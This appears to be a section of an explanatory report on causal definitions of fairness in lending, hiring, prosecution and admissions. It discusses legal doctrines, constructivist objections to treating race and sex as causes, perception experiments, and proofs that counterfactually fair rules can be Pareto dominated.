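Part of the answer comes from American law. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than another, which the law may allow if the rule is a *business necessity*. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, associate disparate treatment with the direct effect and disparate impact with indirect ones. They represent business necessity as a list of allowed paths, which they say societal consensus and legal requirements usually determine. On this reading, the lender in the table does not commit disparate treatment, and it may lawfully use neighbourhood only if it can show a business necessity.

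Allowing no paths leads to demographic parity, and allowing every path leads to predictive parity, which means that people with the same prediction have the same average outcome in both groups. Plečko and Bareinboim also require the effect on the prediction along an allowed path to equal the effect on the real outcome along the same path. If credit bands account for a 6-point racial gap in repayment, a model that predicts repayment shouldn't show a 12-point gap through credit bands. This requirement is sensible when the outcome is repayment, but when the outcome is past lending decisions, it preserves any bias in those decisions.

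The direct effect is also an imperfect version of the legal test. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 Supreme Court decision that tells courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". But *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) points out that American employment law also covers cases where race or sex was one motivating factor among others. Suppose an employer rejects a woman partly because of her sex, but would have rejected her anyway because she had no licence. The direct effect of sex on the decision is zero, although it was one of the employer's motives.

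### Is sex separate from its effects?

A causal graph with an arrow from sex to choice of department treats them as two separate things. It also assumes modularity, meaning that an intervention on one part of the graph leaves the other causal relations unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main objection is that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category, just as August is by definition part of summer in the northern hemisphere and doesn't cause it.

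Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate this with religion. Someone could draw a graph in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass and believe in papal infallibility. Under modularity, we could then imagine all Catholics going to a Saturday service at a temple instead of to Mass, with Catholicism otherwise unchanged. But a religion whose members did that would be a different religion. They accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass, and their objection is about Catholicism as a category.

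They then ask why discrimination by sex is worse than an arbitrary dislike. An admissions officer who refused people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but nobody would worry about discrimination in the usual sense, because earlobes have no social significance. We would worry if society steered people with attached earlobes towards some careers and away from others. On this view, the direct effect of sex is objectionable because of the patterns that the graph lists as separate effects of sex. Calculating how a university would treat women if they applied to mathematics as often as men means describing a world in which being a woman means something else. Kohler-Hausmann had argued earlier, in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), that "discrimination" both describes an act and judges it, so a causal finding alone can't establish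 it.

The objection is strongest against total effects. To say what credit band a Black applicant would have had as a white person, an analyst has to imagine a different life for them, and it isn't clear which parents, schools and neighbourhood that life would include. The objection is weaker against the direct effect on one applicant, because a lender can treat one file differently without changing what race means in society.

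### Does the objection apply to matching?

Matching compares two real people, so it doesn't seem to require that anyone could have had another race. But it does assume that the same record means the same thing for both of them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, deny this. In their example, police arrest a Black man and a white man in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. A prosecutor may find the Black man's presence there unremarkable and the white man's surprising. Matching the men on location can therefore make their cases differ in how the prosecutor sees them.

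Suppose police make an arrest for 30% of offences by Black residents and 10% of offences by white residents. Three prior arrests then correspond to about 10 offences for a Black suspect and about 30 for a white one. Researchers comparing Black and white suspects would therefore have to choose between matching on arrests and matching on conduct, because people with the same arrest record would have behaved differently.

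Suppose a study finds that prosecutors charge white suspects more often than Black suspects with the same number of arrests. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this shows discrimination against white suspects only if prosecutors ought to give the same number of arrests the same weight for both groups. They were criticizing Gaebler and colleagues, who found that race had little effect on charging and distinguished the prosecutors' own discrimination from what had happened earlier. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that earlier discrimination helped create the associations that a prosecutor brings to a Black suspect's file.

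Gaebler and colleagues accept that race has no clear starting point. Even birth doesn't work, they say, because the parents' race came earlier. They note that the total effect of race from a police stop onward is also a second-stage effect if the process begins when the officer first sees the person. Their estimate still answers a useful question, but whether an estimate of zero means that prosecutors treat people fairly depends on how prosecutors should read an arrest record, which the estimate can't show.

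### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

The most common reply to the constructivist objection is to vary only the race a decision-maker perceives, as Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011. This does not require imagining the life an applicant would have had as a member of another race, because only the file or the reader's perception of the applicant changes.

Experimenters can do this directly. In the best-known study, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned Black- or white-sounding names to résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Because the names were assigned at random, they had no systematic connection with the qualifications, so the comparison doesn't depend on finding good matches or assuming exchangeability.

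The experiment measures the effect of a name, including anything the name suggests. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite studies in which Black names triggered beliefs about social class and criminal records. A researcher could block those beliefs by stating each applicant's background on the résumé, but her measure of discrimination would then exclude their effects. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that a better résumé raised callbacks more for white names than for Black ones. This supports Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point that employers read the same credentials differently for different applicants.

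This approach suits the direct effect much better than the total effect, because a change in perception can't alter anything settled earlier, such as a credit band.

Mossé and colleagues reply differently, describing race as a higher-level summary of more specific features, as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at red objects but not blue ones, we can say that the colour red causes the pecking, or that crimson does. Nobody thinks it is a problem that an object can't change from red to blue while staying crimson. In the same way, changing a person's race means changing some of the features that make it up, so the fact that race can't vary separately from them is no objection.

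This reply requires the researcher to list those features and say how they correspond to race. If changing a name lowers the approval rate by 5 points and changing a neighbourhood lowers it by 30, "the effect of race" has no single value. Mossé and colleagues say that their framework still requires moral judgement, but it gives people a precise statement to argue about. Loftus and colleagues likewise treat a causal model as a set of explicit assumptions that others can contest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also want researchers to state their assumptions, but they think a causal graph leaves out the most important ones.

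### Letting other traits change with race

Both sides of this debate have mostly assumed that defining an effect of race requires holding everything else equal. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that researchers can choose whether to do this. He defines the effect by comparing how a decision-maker would respond to either of two people of different races. The two people may have the same neighbourhood and arrest record, or each may have those typical of their group. Both comparisons are causal because they concern how the same decision-maker would respond to each person.

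Suppose the lender's approval rates in this report's first example (0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3) came from an experiment with invented files. If the groups are the same size, 55% of all applicants are in the high credit band. Giving both groups this mix produces Leavitt's all-else-equal effect, 0.55 × (−0.1) + 0.45 × (−0.2) = −0.145. Giving each group its own mix produces his within-race effect, which is the full −0.28. Choosing between these effects means deciding whether to match on the credit band.

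Leavitt shows that an experiment can avoid confounding without holding everything equal, although researchers often say that doing so is necessary. Each decision-maker must have the same chance of receiving each kind of file, or differences between decision-makers could look like effects of race. But race can be related to the other traits in the files, because the researcher can average the responses to each kind of file and weight the averages afterwards, as long as the experiment includes every kind that gets any weight.

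He applies this to an experiment by Zárate and colleagues, in which Hispanic adults in the United States rated an invented politician called either Josh Martin or Josué Martínez. Some of them heard a speech that included two sentences in Spanish. These are the average ratings, from 0 to 1:

| Accent in Spanish | Anglo candidate | Hispanic candidate |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Native | 0.63 | 0.62 |

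With accent held equal, the effect of being Hispanic is −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. But among real candidates for the House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish, 83% of Hispanic candidates had a native accent and 96% of Anglo candidates had an American accent. When the accents are weighted by these shares, the Hispanic candidate averages 0.60 and the Anglo candidate 0.50, so the effect becomes 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.15.

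Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters prefer a Hispanic candidate who speaks as Hispanic candidates usually do. That is a fair description, but the whole 0.10 comes from the accent, and the Anglo candidate with a native accent did just as well. The result shows a preference for Hispanic candidates only if the accent counts as part of being Hispanic. Similarly, a lender that ignored race and approved everyone in the high band would show a within-race effect of −0.30. Leavitt's argument answers the claim that causal methods can't handle a socially constructed category, but it doesn't settle which effect counts as discrimination.

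Leavitt doesn't claim that one effect is always right, and he also allows mixed ones. In health care, a 2002 report by the Institute of Medicine excluded differences due to clinical need or patients' preferences from its definition of a racial disparity. Researchers who follow it hold health status equal and let income differ between the groups, which treats health as an allowed mediator. Leavitt leaves for future work the extension from experiments to recorded decisions, where the conditions for matching would still have to hold.

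### Rules that every party would want to change

Even if everyone agreed on the allowed paths, a causally fair rule could have bad results. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) consider a college with limited places and several parties who judge its admissions. All the parties want more graduates and agree on which applicants within a group are stronger, but they differ in how much they value diversity, if at all. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every population, a rule that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is strongly *Pareto dominated*, meaning there is another rule within the same limit on places that every party prefers.

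A small example shows why. A college has 100 places and 100 applicants from each group. A high test result is achieved by 70 advantaged and 40 disadvantaged applicants, and everyone else has a low one. If admitted, 80% of those with high results and 40% of those with low results would graduate. Suppose that being in the disadvantaged group never raises anyone's result. Counterfactual fairness then fixes the chances of admission:

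1. Disadvantaged applicants with high results would also have had high results in the advantaged group, so both kinds of applicant need the same chance, p.
2. Of the 70 advantaged applicants with high results, 30 would have had low ones in the disadvantaged group. Their chance, p, must equal the average over their possible results, (4/7)p + (3/7)q, where q is the chance of a disadvantaged applicant with a low result. So q = p.
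3. Advantaged applicants with low results would have had low results in the disadvantaged group too, so their chance is also p.

The college has to hold a lottery. It admits 50 people from each group, and 62 of the 100 graduate. It could instead admit 49 advantaged applicants with high results, all 40 disadvantaged applicants with high results and 11 disadvantaged applicants with low ones. About 76 would graduate, and 51 of the students would be disadvantaged, so every party would prefer this rule.

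Nilforoshan and colleagues' general proof of the lottery result is similar. The applicant with the best chance of admission must have the same chance as the average of all their possible counterparts. Since no counterpart can have a better chance, they must all have the same one. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the college had to admit people at random under both counterfactual fairness and a path-specific version. If the file also includes age, and race doesn't affect age, the college may admit people by age but still can't use test results.

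The lottery result has exceptions. If race shifts everyone's test result by the same amount, the college can use a separate cut-off for each group, as the lender does with 660 and 610. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such exact shifts are rare, which seems right. The result also holds only if the rule must be fair among people with the same full record. Some path-specific definitions that compare people on fewer features don't force a lottery, although the rules that satisfy them are usually still dominated.

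In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) accept that fairness and usefulness almost always conflict. For each path, they calculate how much removing its effect worsens the predictions and how much it narrows the gap between groups. A court could use these figures to judge a claim of business necessity, because a lender that can remove a path's effect with almost no loss of accuracy has little excuse for keeping it. This approach replaces an all-or-nothing requirement with a smaller decision about each path, though it doesn't refute Nilforoshan and colleagues.

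Their theorem also considers only outcomes. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to refuse a person because of race might prefer the lottery even though it produces fewer graduates, and the theorem does not cover that preference. The better rule in the example admits all 40 disadvantaged applicants with high results but only 49 of the 70 advantaged ones. A matching check would detect this difference, and an American college would have to consider the Supreme Court's decision in the Harvard case, which ended affirmative action. If the college ignored race and filled its 100 places at random from the 110 applicants with high results, the rule would pass a matching check and 80 students would graduate, but only about 36 of those admitted would come from the disadvantaged group.
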